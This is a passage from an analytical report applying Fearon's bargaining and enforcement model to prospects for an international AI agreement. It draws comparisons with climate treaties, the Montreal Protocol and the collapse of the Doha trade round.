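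Unequal deals are harder to enforce than even ones. With a = 1.2 and the other numbers as before, both countries would comply with an even deal as long as the detection lag were no more than 6.9 years. If the deal split the gain 0.7 to 0.3, the country with the larger share would comply with a lag of up to 10.3 years, but the other would cheat if the lag were longer than 4.4 years.

### Patience helps enforcement and hardens bargaining

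The table shows how the discount rate affects both phases, with deals of 0.7 and 0.3 and everything else unchanged:

| Discount rate a year | Average delay before a deal | Longest detection lag the deal survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 years | 8.8 years |
| 0.10 | 4 years | 4.4 years |
| 0.20 | 2 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.40 | 1 year | 1.1 years |

Axelrod and other theorists of conditional cooperation concentrated on enforcement, where patience helps. But patient countries also care more about getting good terms, since they will live with those terms for longer. Fearon concludes that the longer governments expect a set of rules to last, the harder it may be for them to agree on it. Snidal had suggested in 1985 that states might care more about the division of gains when they give more weight to the future, but he thought the stability of coordination would usually matter more.

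The two countries can lose the same share of an agreement's value even when the delay is longer. At r = 0.10, an agreement reached today is worth 10 points to them together. During a standoff, each country is indifferent between waiting and conceding, so each expects only the 3 points it would get by conceding, and together they lose 40 per cent of the value. At r = 0.05, they expect 12 points out of 20, again a 40 per cent loss. However, people elsewhere who are exposed to the danger go without a safety rule for twice as long if the delay is eight years rather than four.

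Greater fear of having no agreement helps with both bargaining and enforcement. If the cost of having no agreement rises from 0.2 to 0.6 points a year for each country, the average delay at r = 0.10 falls from 4 years to 2.2, and the unequal deal holds with a lag of up to 6.9 years instead of 4.4. Evidence that unregulated AI is dangerous could therefore make a rule quicker to negotiate and easier to enforce, if both governments believe it.

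Better monitoring can also delay agreement, because making more deals enforceable gives countries something to bargain over. Suppose A loses nothing without an agreement, so c₁ is 0, while B still loses 0.2 a year. With a detection lag of four years and r = 0.10, A would break deal y, which gives it only 0.3, but B would keep deal x. Since only x is enforceable, B accepts it at once. If inspectors cut the lag to two years, both deals become enforceable. B then has a reason to hold out for y, and a standoff would last five years on average.

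By the same logic, the less patient country can get the better deal, whereas in Rubinstein's bargaining model the more patient party gets the larger share. Suppose both countries again lose 0.2 a year without a deal, the lag is two years, and the discount rate is 0.10 for A and 0.30 for B. B would now break deal x, which gives it 0.3, while A would keep deal y, which B prefers. A has to accept y because B cannot be relied on to keep any other deal.

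Blaydes (2004), in *Rewarding Impatience*, derived this result from a simpler version of Fearon's model and used it to argue that OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, lets its relatively poor, populous and unstable members overproduce because they discount the future more heavily. Goodrich (2006), in *A Comment on ‘Rewarding Impatience’*, identified computer-related errors in the statistical analysis, and Blaydes published a reply. The theoretical result does not depend on the OPEC data.

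### The talks that never start

If neither deal is enforceable, the countries have no reason to bargain seriously. Each expects both to cheat, so a country might agree to any terms without intending to keep them, or hold out forever. In such cases, Fearon expects governments to discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague statements or framework agreements for political reasons, or not talk at all.

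Serious negotiations happen mainly where governments already think they could enforce a deal. Because of this selection effect, people who study those negotiations will find governments arguing about terms and saying little about cheating. Fearon finds this pattern in the literature on trade and arms talks. The pattern shows that disputes over terms are common, but it does not establish that they block more agreements than fear of cheating does, because that fear may have prevented other talks from starting.

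The treaties that states sign are a biased sample too, because states may choose ones that are easy to keep. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) compare this to a school orchestra that has lost three-quarters of its rehearsals. A school board member hears few mistakes and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

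Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires states to depart a long way from what they would have done without it. In their example, two states each begin with tariffs of 100 per cent and can punish a violation by suspending their agreement. Deeper tariff cuts need longer suspensions, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to enforce a cut of 5 per cent. A cut of about 37 per cent requires the threat of a permanent one, and no threat of suspension can enforce a deeper cut.

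Fearon replies that if fear of cheating were keeping states from much better agreements, their leaders should be unhappy about it and looking for ways to improve monitoring. He suggests studying whole issue areas over time instead of individual negotiations. For AI, that means looking at rules governments have never seriously negotiated, such as limits on training, as well as the ones they have argued about.

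Governments that see no gain from a rule will not negotiate, so a lack of talks is not by itself evidence of an enforcement problem. Funding for research on how to verify a limit is better evidence, because a government has a reason to fund it if it wants a limit but fears cheating, and not if it doesn't want a limit at all.

### What the model leaves out

The most restrictive assumption is that only two deals are possible. A and B could normally propose something in between, and if each knew how much the other valued a deal, they would agree at once, as in Rubinstein's model. Fearon defends the assumption by noting that a government may need the consent of several agencies and interest groups before it can make a new offer. He adds that models with this restriction have explained the length of labour strikes better than models in which the parties can make any offer.

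Assuming complete information is also unrealistic, and it produces a result that few people would accept as a description of how power works. Suppose A loses 0.2 points for each year without an agreement and B loses 0.6. A gives way first about 64 per cent of the time, even though B loses more by waiting. This happens because B will wait only if A is quite likely to concede, so in equilibrium A must concede faster.

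Fearon's second version of the model removes this oddity. The winner now gets the whole point each year, and each country's yearly cost of having no agreement is between 1 and 2, but only that country knows the exact figure. A country with a cost of c holds out for (1/r) × ln[c/(2(c − 1))] years. At r = 0.10, that is about six months for a cost of 1.9, four years for 1.5 and eleven years for 1.2. The country with the lower cost now wins, and by waiting it proves that its cost is low.

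A lower discount rate still lengthens the dispute, which lasts about 0.31/r years on average, or roughly three years at r = 0.10. (Fearon's article gives a figure of about 1/r. That is the average time at which the more stubborn country would give way, whereas the dispute ends when the less stubborn one does.)

If countries have private information and can make any offer they like, theory gives no clear prediction of how long they will take to agree. When delay does them little harm, they settle almost immediately in some equilibria, but in others they hold out longer because a country has to wait longer to prove that it is in a strong position. Fearon's result is therefore a reason to expect patient governments to get stuck sometimes, but not always.

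A third country can also change the bargaining. A country that holds out risks exclusion if the others can make a deal without it, and Fearon notes that this risk works much like a higher discount rate. The risk puts little pressure on a country whose participation is essential. Britain or South Korea might worry that others would write AI rules without it, but an agreement on frontier AI that left out the United States or China would not cover many of the most capable models.

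The main prediction has been hard to test because nobody can observe a government's discount rate directly. In one attempt, David Bearce, Katharine Floros and Heather Elko McKibben used shared membership of international organisations, economic growth and the time until the next election as indicators of it. Tingley points out in *The Dark Side of the Future* that these could also affect bargaining in other ways.

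Tingley used laboratory experiments, where the researcher can set the chance that a game will continue. One player proposed how to divide a resource, and if the other refused, a costly lottery gave one of them all of it. When the players' chances in the lottery shifted over time, a higher chance of future rounds made these breakdowns more common, especially once players had some experience. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, also found that subjects chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important. Both experiments show that patience can do harm through changes in the players' relative strength, but neither tests whether patient parties hold out longer for better terms.

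### When the chance to agree may not last

Many people who want an AI agreement think governments have only a few years to reach one. Fearon finds that countries settle sooner when they have less time to enjoy the benefits of cooperation, as when central banks act together to stabilise a currency. But a deadline for signing an agreement has different effects from a limit on how long the agreement would be useful.

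Suppose first that the window for signing a deal may close, but that any deal signed in time will keep its value. This could happen if one country is about to gain a lead so large that it will no longer accept limits. Fearon does not model this case, but his method extends to it. Suppose the original numbers still apply, with r = 0.10, and the countries expect the window to stay open for ten years on average. If it closes, they permanently bear the losses from having no agreement. Each country gives way sooner, and the dispute ends after about 1.7 years on average instead of four, but there is a one-in-six chance that the window closes first. If they expect the window to stay open for only two years on average, the dispute ends within about six months on average, and the chance that the window closes first rises to one in four.

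A deadline of this kind gives both countries a reason to hurry, but either may still hold out in the hope that the other will give way. It doesn't change the enforcement phase, because a deal signed in time is worth as much as it would be without the deadline.

Suppose the agreement may stop being useful, as a temporary pause would once someone had built the system it was meant to delay. A 10 per cent chance of this each year has the same effect as raising r from 0.10 to 0.20. The average delay in reaching a deal falls from four years to two, but the longest lag the unequal deal survives also falls, from 4.4 years to 2.2. Countries that agree quickly for this reason will need better monitoring.

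A known end date could be worse, because governments would expect cooperation to fail at the end and so would have no reason to cooperate before then, as in the RAND race model. But governments are unlikely to know exactly when an AI agreement will stop being useful.

A one-time negotiation can also make governments hold out longer. If they expect the first agreement to fix thresholds, baseline dates and the membership of a testing body for decades, they have a lot to gain from better terms. They could reduce the stakes by giving the agreement an expiry date, as is common. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) found that the typical treaty in a random sample had a finite duration, as did over 80 per cent of those on economic matters. But an expiry date would lower the stakes only if the parties did not expect the old terms to become the starting point for the next round.

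### Two tests

One way to find out what is blocking a deal is to ask whether the parties would sign if they could see and respond to every violation immediately. In Fearon's model, this means setting the detection and response time, D, to zero. That makes every deal enforceable but does not shorten the standoff, because D does not appear in the formula for the delay.

Another test is to ask whether the countries would sign if they could freely transfer money or anything else they value. The country that did better under the chosen draft could compensate the other. Each country would then value deals x and y equally, and neither would have a reason to hold out for its favourite.

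The tests are most useful in combination:

| If violations were visible at once | If gains were freely transferable | If both were true | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| They sign | They refuse | They sign | Fear of cheating |
| They refuse | They sign | They sign | Dispute over terms |
| They refuse | They refuse | They sign | Both problems |
| They sign | They sign | They sign | Terms so unequal that one side would cheat |
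| They refuse | They refuse | They refuse | No mutual gain, a shift in power or hidden information |

Before inspectors arrived, the two countries in the report's first example belonged in the third row. Both would have cheated on either draft without penalties, and adding penalties would not have settled their disagreement about which draft to sign.

In the fourth row, either change is enough to produce a deal. Suppose the only workable text splits the gain 0.7 to 0.3 and the detection lag is five years. The country with 0.3 would cheat, because the deal survives a lag of at most 4.4 years. Either faster detection or a payment of 0.1 points a year from the other country would solve this. The payment would make the split 0.6 to 0.4, and the deal would then survive a lag of up to 5.6 years. The payment would have to be made every year and stop if the recipient cheated, because a single payment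 in advance would not change the recipient's later choices.

In the last row, no transfer can make both countries better off if their joint gain from a rule is less than what they expect without one. But talks could also fail in this row when a deal would benefit both. Lake and Wan trace the bargaining theory of war to the economist Ronald Coase's conditions for efficient bargaining: a legal framework for liability, perfect information and no transaction costs. Free transfers meet only some of these conditions. Countries that hide their minimum terms could argue about the size of the payment just as they argued about the text.

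A country that expects to lose power under the deal might also refuse, even with perfect monitoring, unless it received enough compensation before the shift in power. Fearon's standard for this explanation requires evidence that leaders expected a particular disadvantage to expose them later to military danger or economic extortion. Evidence that a government worried about its partner's gains is not enough, because any government that wants a better deal will worry about them.

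### What each account predicts

Nobody can run these tests exactly, but the accounts also predict different behaviour. The table treats each obstacle as if it were the only one:

| | Free-riding or cheating | Dispute over terms | No mutual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of haggling | Inspection, penalties and who else must join | Thresholds, definitions, baseline dates and who runs the tests | Whether to have a rule at all |
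| Who holds out | Countries that can leave the cost to others, or that expect others to cheat | Countries that can afford to wait, each in favour of its own draft | A country that sees little danger or expects to win, whatever the draft |
| Conduct without a treaty | Countries take fewer costly precautions than they would if others matched them | Countries adopt the rules they prefer at home and urge others to copy them | The reluctant country takes only the precautions that benefit it directly |

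What negotiators argue about is the easiest of these to observe and the least reliable. Because of the selection effect, talks that reach a detailed text will mostly be about terms. Some topics also fit more than one column. For example, a dispute over who runs the tests may be about catching violations, access to a rival's secrets, or both.

Which countries hold out is a more useful clue to what is blocking a deal when many countries take part. If small countries with little at stake stay out while large ones contribute, free-riding is the more likely explanation. If the holdouts are powerful countries that have each proposed a different text, a dispute over terms is more likely. Racing complicates this, because a powerful country may also refuse a limit that it expects its rival to break. That is an enforcement problem, so the country should become more willing to sign as inspection improves.

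What a government does without a treaty is the hardest evidence to fake, because precautions take money and time. A government that already makes its developers run expensive tests is probably not holding out to save the cost of testing. If two governments do this under incompatible rules, and each proposes its own rule as the international standard, they closely resemble A and B with their two drafts. But different national laws are weak evidence if they require only what developers would have done anyway. A country may also take precautions alone because it gains enough from its own safety, like a member of Olson's "privileged" group.

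Governments' statements about trust are less reliable. A government that dislikes a draft's terms may say it cannot trust the other side to comply, because that sounds more respectable than asking for a larger share. If the other side believes this claim, it may offer better terms to keep the talks alive. Fearon notes that the American military's objections to the monitoring of an arms treaty with the Soviet Union in the 1970s were often cover for disliking the terms.

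Fearon's enforcement formula offers one way to check such a claim. Under the 0.7/0.3 deal, the country with the smaller share is more tempted to cheat, so its partner has more reason to worry. If the country with the smaller share is the one complaining about trust, the complaint may really be about its share. This check assumes that both countries would gain equally from cheating, but a country with many secret data centres might be tempted to cheat even on a deal that favoured it.

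A better check is to offer the safeguard the government says it needs. If it distrusts the other side's reports, the other side can offer inspections on equal terms. A government worried about cheating should then move closer to signing, while one that wants better terms will probably find another objection. A refusal is not conclusive, because a government could sincerely fear both cheating and inspections, which might expose military or commercial secrets.

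## Climate agreements: one record, two explanations

Governments have negotiated over climate change since the early 1990s, and much of the theory of free-riding between states developed around those talks. In the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, states agreed to prevent dangerous warming but accepted no binding limits on their emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for industrialised countries only. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target. Global emissions kept rising for most of this period, and scholars disagree about why.

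### The free-rider reading, and its rival

Kyoto required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, by 2008–2012. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada ratified it, let its emissions grow and withdrew in 2011, when its environment minister said complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by refusing a new target or by leaving. On the free-rider reading, Kyoto failed as Barrett's coalition model would predict, because it required costly cuts and had no way to punish countries that stayed out.

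Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement, but each sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. *Does the world free ride on US pledges* estimates that the pledges, if countries kept them all, would lower global emissions by 12 to 24 per cent in 2030 compared with earlier forecasts. Governments are supposed to strengthen their pledges every five years. ZEW's *Combatting Free-Rider Incentives* describes an experiment in which a similar ratchet did not help. Cooperative players contributed less at first because they feared exploitation, and their later increases did not make up for it.

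The same history also supports the explanation that countries disagree over who gains and who pays. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution opposing any treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American economy. A senator who feared free-riding would have voted for it, and so would one who wanted better terms or represented a coal state. *Low-Energy Fridays*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, attributes Republicans' reluctance about climate talks to the unequal burdens that other countries propose, but also calls climate change a classic prisoner's dilemma.

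Russia's behaviour is harder to explain as free-riding. Kyoto could take effect only if the industrialised countries that ratified it had produced 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused, the protocol could not reach that threshold without Russia. Russia obtained more generous credit for its forests in 2001 and the EU's support for its entry to the World Trade Organization in 2004, and ratified later that year. Joining placed little burden on Russia because its emissions had collapsed along with the Soviet economy. It held out for better terms and then joined, as the distributional account predicts for a country whose consent is essential.

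### Nordhaus's climate club

If free-riding is the main obstacle, staying out has to become expensive. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to do this in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Each club member would charge emitters at least an agreed price for carbon and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them. Nordhaus wanted a simple penalty large enough to persuade governments to join. He also expected a small tariff to cost members little or even benefit them, so they would have no reason to waive it.

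Nordhaus modelled 15 regions, with carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no club was stable. At the lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few per cent brought in most regions. Higher carbon prices required higher tariffs, and a price of $100 was hard to sustain even with a 10 per cent tariff.

The ten-country example from the free-rider account shows how a tariff changes the incentives. Suppose each member's tariff lowers every outsider's payoff by 1 point and doesn't affect the member's own. A country that leaves a treaty with ten members gets 27 − 9 = 18, which is less than the 20 it gets by staying, so all ten stay. If only four countries have joined, an outsider gets 12 − 4 = 8 by staying out and 5 by joining, so the treaty remains small. Outsiders gain by joining only once there are eight members. A club therefore needs a large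 founding group, and the founders have to agree on a carbon price before they can penalize outsiders.

Marketplace's *Could ‘free riders’ derail climate talks?* (2015) quotes Claussen, a veteran of the negotiations, who had "significant difficulty" with the idea of sanctions. In a Boston Review (2024) forum, Diwan and Simons favoured a more "responsible" version of the club, and another contributor agreed with them that the pure version would probably end in "dystopia". A single carbon price burdens a poor country that runs on coal much more than a rich one that has already closed its mines.

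The EU has adopted a much narrower measure than Nordhaus's tariff. For goods imported from 2026, it charges for the carbon emitted in making certain products, such as steel and cement. Even so, exporting countries object to it, so a penalty meant to stop free-riding has added to the disputes over terms. According to OGN News, the 2025 UN climate summit in Belém, Brazil (COP30), set up three annual dialogues on trade after several earlier attempts to put such measures on the agenda had failed.

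### Do governments wait for one another?

Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argue that free-riding explains much less of this record than most scholars assume. On their reading, the free-rider account predicts that governments will do more when others do more and less when others do less, and that they will do little until a treaty limits free-riding. After reviewing quantitative data, archival records and interviews with political elites, they conclude that governments adopt climate policies whatever other countries do, and with or without such a treaty.

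Some well-known cases fit this claim. Finland and Norway began taxing carbon in 1990 and 1991, before the UNFCCC existed, and the EU ratified Kyoto in 2002, a year after Bush rejected it. But the EU also gave free emission permits to industries that faced foreign competition, which suggests that other countries' actions affected how it designed its policy, though perhaps not whether it adopted one.

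Aklin and Mildenberger also argue that much of the evidence for free-riding would look the same if free-riding did not matter. A government that delays a carbon tax and blames China may fear that China will free-ride, or it may be protecting its own coal companies and using China as an excuse.

Aklin and Mildenberger propose that distributive conflict explains climate policy better than free-riding does, but they mean conflict inside countries, between people who would gain from a climate policy and people who would lose. A government does little when the policy's opponents are powerful, and may do a lot after they lose an election. The dispute between A and B is different because it is between two governments that want an agreement but prefer different drafts. If governments ignored what others did, disputes between them over terms would explain as little as free-riding does. Evidence for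 Aklin and Mildenberger's view therefore does not automatically support the international version of the distributional account.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, object that standard models of collective action imply neither of the two predictions, so evidence against the predictions is not evidence against the models. A small example shows how this can be true. Suppose each of ten countries can cut its emissions by any number of units. A country loses 1 point for the first unit it cuts, 2 for the second, 3 for the third and so on, and each unit gains every country 3 points. A country that considers only itself stops at three units, because it would lose 4 points from the fourth and gain 3. If the ten countries maximised their joint gain, each would cut 30 units, so all of them are free-riding. Yet they all cut emissions without a treaty, and each cuts the same amount whatever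 the others do.

Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *Reply*, maintained that there was still no empirical evidence for free-riding in climate politics. Kennard and Schnakenberg's objection limits what the 2020 article can show, because a government that acts alone may still be doing much less than it would if others matched it. But the objection also makes the free-rider account harder to test, since it is now compatible with governments that act early and ignore one another.

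*Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) tests a prediction that avoids this problem. A country with a larger share of the world's people suffers a larger share of the damage from its own emissions. In the example above, a country that gained 6 points from each unit instead of 3 would cut six units. If free-riding were the main reason for weak climate policy, populous countries should charge more for carbon than less populous ones that are otherwise similar. The paper compares carbon prices in 2020, allowing for many other differences between countries, and does not find this pattern. This is better evidence against the free-riding explanation than the fact that some governments act alone, though carbon prices are only one kind of climate policy and a single year of data cannot rule out free-riding as a lesser cause.

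Aldal's *Exploring the problem structure of policy making* also compares the two accounts, using governments' own explanations of their climate policies. It covers Australia, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, the five states that submitted stronger Paris targets in 2022. Aldal searched their statements at UN climate summits and their domestic press releases from 2021 and 2022 for the arguments each account predicts. All five governments used both kinds. They made collective-action arguments more often abroad than at home, and more often in 2022 than in 2021. The two democracies mentioned domestic distributive conflict more often than the autocracies did.

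Governments may have chosen these arguments to suit their audiences, since a speech to other states is a natural place to ask them to do more. All five governments had also just strengthened their targets, so the study can't show what stops a government from doing so.

### Owners of assets that climate policy would devalue

Colgan, Green and Hale (2020), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, explain why the losers from climate policy fight so hard. They distinguish owners of assets that worsen climate change, such as oil fields and cattle farms, from owners of assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property and fisheries. Strong climate policy reduces the value of the first kind of asset, while weak policy lets warming reduce the value of the second.

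Because wealth brings political influence, each decision also affects later ones. A carbon tax that shrinks the coal industry leaves it with less money to lobby against the next tax. If governments delay, coal companies stay rich enough to block the next attempt. Colgan and colleagues call the conflict "existential" when a group could entirely lose something of central importance. A coal company can bargain over a slightly lower price for coal, but it has much less to bargain over with a government that intends to close every mine.

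Their best example is Saudi Arabia, which worked to undermine the UN climate panel's report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. A free-rider would welcome other countries' emissions cuts, but Saudi Arabia tried to prevent them because they would reduce the value of its oil. This obstruction fits neither free-riding nor a dispute between parties that all want some agreement. Saudi Arabia might prefer no agreement to any effective one unless others compensated it very generously.

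The Belém summit produced a similar division. More than 80 countries wanted the final text to include a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but they accounted for only 7 per cent of world fossil fuel production, according to Health Policy Watch's *COP30 ends with plans to make more plans*. The text left the plan out. UN climate decisions need consensus, so the producers could block the plan without proposing an alternative.

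Colgan and colleagues think that compensation could reduce this resistance, as it did when Britain paid slave owners after abolishing slavery. But they doubt that ordinary bargaining theory helps much with climate change, because the payments would be enormous and the theory explains little about how a country's preferences change. For example, a country that has closed its coal mines will want different terms from those it wanted ten years earlier.

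### What voters want from other countries

Governments would have a strong reason to wait for each other if voters refused to pay for climate policy until other countries did. In *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom about a carbon tax. Some read that their own country would introduce the tax, while others read that both their country and other major economies would. Support was 53 per cent in the first group and 59 per cent in the second. The difference almost disappeared among people who had also read that the tax would prevent only a few climate harms.

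In a second experiment, which added the United States, people chose between policy packages with different costs at home and abroad. Support fell by 17 percentage points when the cost to households at home rose from the lowest level to a high one. Higher costs abroad also reduced support, by about a third as much. A pure free-rider would instead want other countries to spend more, since people at home would benefit for nothing. Bechtel and colleagues suggest that people may feel pressure to match what others spend, or may not want foreigners to suffer.

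Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in major emitting countries and reached a different conclusion. In one, respondents said how much their own country should cut after learning of another country's pledge. A conditional pledge ("we will do this if you do") made no difference. An unconditional pledge slightly raised the cuts people wanted, but only if it went further than what they already favoured. Conditional pledges by poorer countries usually made people elsewhere less willing to send them money, unless those countries also promised a lot unconditionally.

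In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed about 3,000 people in China and about 3,000 in the United States. People in both countries cared how much other countries contributed, but the researchers concluded that broken promises by other countries were unlikely to destroy support at home. Aklin and colleagues report a similar result from earlier work by Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz. Americans in that research wanted to do more when other countries did more, but there was little sign that they wanted to do less when others fell short.

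The experiments' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Other countries' efforts can add a few percentage points of support, which might decide a close vote, but most people who favour climate policy do so regardless of what other countries do. The results are weaker evidence about governments, which also listen to companies and know that people answering a survey do not have to pay the tax.

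### Who pays: the dispute between countries

Countries have argued since 1992 about how to divide the burden. The UNFCCC gave states "common but differentiated responsibilities" and listed the industrialised countries that had to act first. Developing countries argued that the rich had caused most of the warming and could better afford to stop it. The United States replied that a treaty that left out China and India would not work and would be unfair to American industry. The Paris Agreement ended the strict division of duties on emissions by letting each country choose its own target, but under Article 9.1 developed countries still "shall provide" climate finance to developing ones.

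In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020. By the OECD's count, they first reached that sum in 2022. At the 2024 summit in Baku, governments set a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". They also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all sources, including private investors. Many developing countries had wanted much more of that money to come from public budgets. Rich countries wanted newer economic powers, such as China and the Gulf states, to share the obligation.

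The dispute continued in Belém, where a group of developing countries and the Arab states asked for a three-year programme on Article 9.1 alone, according to OGN News. They got a two-year programme on the whole of Article 9, which also covers voluntary contributions by other countries. A footnote added that the decision did not prejudge how countries would carry out the $300 billion goal. S&P Global reports that governments also agreed to triple climate adaptation finance by 2035. A critic quoted in Dawn complained that rich countries had broken their earlier promise of $40 billion a year by 2025 and had left the baseline for the tripling vague.

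This is a distributional dispute of the kind A and B had, over baselines, dates and who counts as a contributor. Aklin and colleagues report that over 120 countries have made part of their Paris targets conditional on money or on what others do, so some further cuts may depend on how the dispute ends. But money might not settle it. Kono and Montinola's *Foreign Aid and Climate Change Policy* (2019) found little evidence that climate aid makes recipients do more about emissions. Donors therefore have reason to doubt that their aid will have that effect, and recipients have seen donors miss their deadlines, so each side has a problem with the other's promises as well as with its own share.

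President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In January 2026 he also ordered a withdrawal from the UNFCCC itself. According to USC Dornsife, China and the EU responded to the Paris decision in July 2025 by jointly promising to strengthen and meet their own targets. This response does not look like retaliation against a free-rider, though a joint statement is much easier to make than a cut in emissions.

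At the June 2026 talks in Bonn, negotiators failed to agree on faster emission cuts or on money for adaptation, and finance was again among the main sources of tension, according to Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026). They left both questions to the COP31 summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November. The finance dispute has weakened and delayed UN decisions, but governments have still adopted them, and the dispute cannot explain why countries that receive no aid also do too little.

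### How the ozone treaty dealt with both problems

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It took effect in 1989. Every UN member state has since joined, and countries have eliminated nearly all consumption of the chemicals it covers.

The negotiators first argued over terms. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had already restricted CFCs in spray cans and wanted everyone to do the same. The European Community had capped its production capacity and proposed a cap for everyone, which would have cost its producers little because they had capacity to spare. The two sides compromised on cutting both production and consumption by half by the end of the 1990s, and in 1990 they agreed to a full phase-out.

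Trade restrictions dealt with free-riding. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Later bans covered products containing the chemicals. A country outside the treaty could not attract CFC factories to supply members, and it had fewer places to buy the chemicals as more countries joined.

Poorer countries objected that they would pay for a problem they had barely caused. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' additional costs, with $160 million for 1991–1993 and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund still operates, with a budget of $965 million for 2024–2026.

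It is hard to tell how much the restrictions and the money each achieved, because they arrived close together. The treaty also had an easier task than Kyoto. Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* reports an American government estimate that the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer cancers, at a cost of $21 billion, even if it were the only country to make the cuts agreed in 1987. A country that expects to gain so much more than it spends will act whatever others do. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes, so producers could replace lost sales in a way that most coal companies can't.

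Enforcement was still imperfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Detecting the rise took about six years, even though anyone can measure the gas in the open air. In 2019 scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell quickly.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

China and the United States produce more than two-fifths of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, but they train most frontier AI models. Either could therefore block an AI deal by refusing to join, much as Russia could have blocked the Kyoto Protocol.

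Developers also replace their leading AI models within months, whereas Kyoto took over seven years to come into force and the Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply. Colgan and colleagues' argument about assets may apply to AI too, because companies that grow richer while governments negotiate will have more influence over what those governments can accept.

The biggest difference with AI is security rivalry. When the Montreal fund paid for new refrigerator factories in China, no donor had to worry that it was strengthening a military opponent. A government that gives a rival chips or safety research might well worry about that. Slowing down in an AI race might also expose a country to attack, which cutting emissions seldom does.

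## Trade rounds and arms limits: who got the better terms

Trade is a useful test of the two accounts because members of the World Trade Organization could already punish cheating when their main negotiations stalled. A member that broke the rules risked a ruling against it and then retaliatory tariffs, as the United States did over steel. If fear of cheating were the main obstacle to agreement, WTO members should have found new agreements easier to reach than members of most international bodies do.

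### The import surge that ended the Doha talks

The Doha Round, which began in 2001, covered trade in farm goods, industrial goods and services. In July 2008 the WTO's head, Pascal Lamy, invited about 30 ministers to Geneva to settle the main terms. Seven members did most of the bargaining: the United States, the EU, Japan, Australia, Brazil, India and China. The talks collapsed after nine days. Lamy said the participants had agreed on 18 of 20 topics and failed on the nineteenth, according to UN News' *Collapse of Doha round of global trade talks disappointing, says Ban* (2008).

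That topic was the special safeguard mechanism, which would let developing countries temporarily raise tariffs to protect their farmers when imports surged or prices fell. Each WTO member has a legal ceiling on its tariff for each product, often well above the tariff it charges. The draft text allowed some extra duty once imports passed 110 per cent of their recent average, according to VoxEU's *The botched Doha Round negotiations on a Special Safeguard Mechanism*. Ministers disagreed about when a safeguard duty could exceed the pre-round ceilings.

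The most detailed account of the offers is a news report reprinted in Scoop's *WTO Mini-Ministerial Ends in Collapse* (2008). India belonged to the G-33, a group of developing countries that wanted strong protection for their farmers. Kanth, in *Safeguards deal rift jeopardises Doha trade talks*, gives India's own figure, which was slightly higher than the group's. In the table, 100 per cent is the average level of imports over the previous three years:

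| Proposal | Imports that trigger the higher duty | Limit on the duty above the old ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| G-33 | 110% | 30% of the ceiling, or 30 percentage points |
| India | 115% | 25–30% |
| Late compromise, first step | 115–120% | 30% of the ceiling, or 8 points |
| Late compromise, second step | 135–140% | 50% of the ceiling, or 12 points |
| Lamy's package of 25 July | 140% | 15% of the ceiling, or 15 points |

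The United States would not accept a trigger below 140 per cent. Exporters cared so much about the level because India's trigger could have applied to ordinary growth in a successful export market. If a country's imports of a crop grow steadily by a little over 7 per cent a year, each year's imports are about 15 per cent above the average for the previous three years, which is enough to reach India's trigger. Steady growth would have to be about 19 per cent a year to reach the American one.

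Importing countries saw the same gap as a period when their farmers would have no extra protection. *The WTO's July 2008 Mini-Ministerial* (2008), from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argues that an import surge of 7 or 8 per cent can ruin a local economy. Its evidence is a study of rice in Nepal, which cannot establish the right trigger for every crop and country.

The form of the limit also affected who gained. China had accepted low tariff ceilings when it joined the WTO. If its ceiling on a product was 8 per cent, a limit of 8 extra percentage points would let it double that ceiling, while a limit of 30 per cent of the ceiling would let it add only 2.4 points. A country with a ceiling of 100 per cent would much prefer the second formula, which would let it add 30 points rather than 8.

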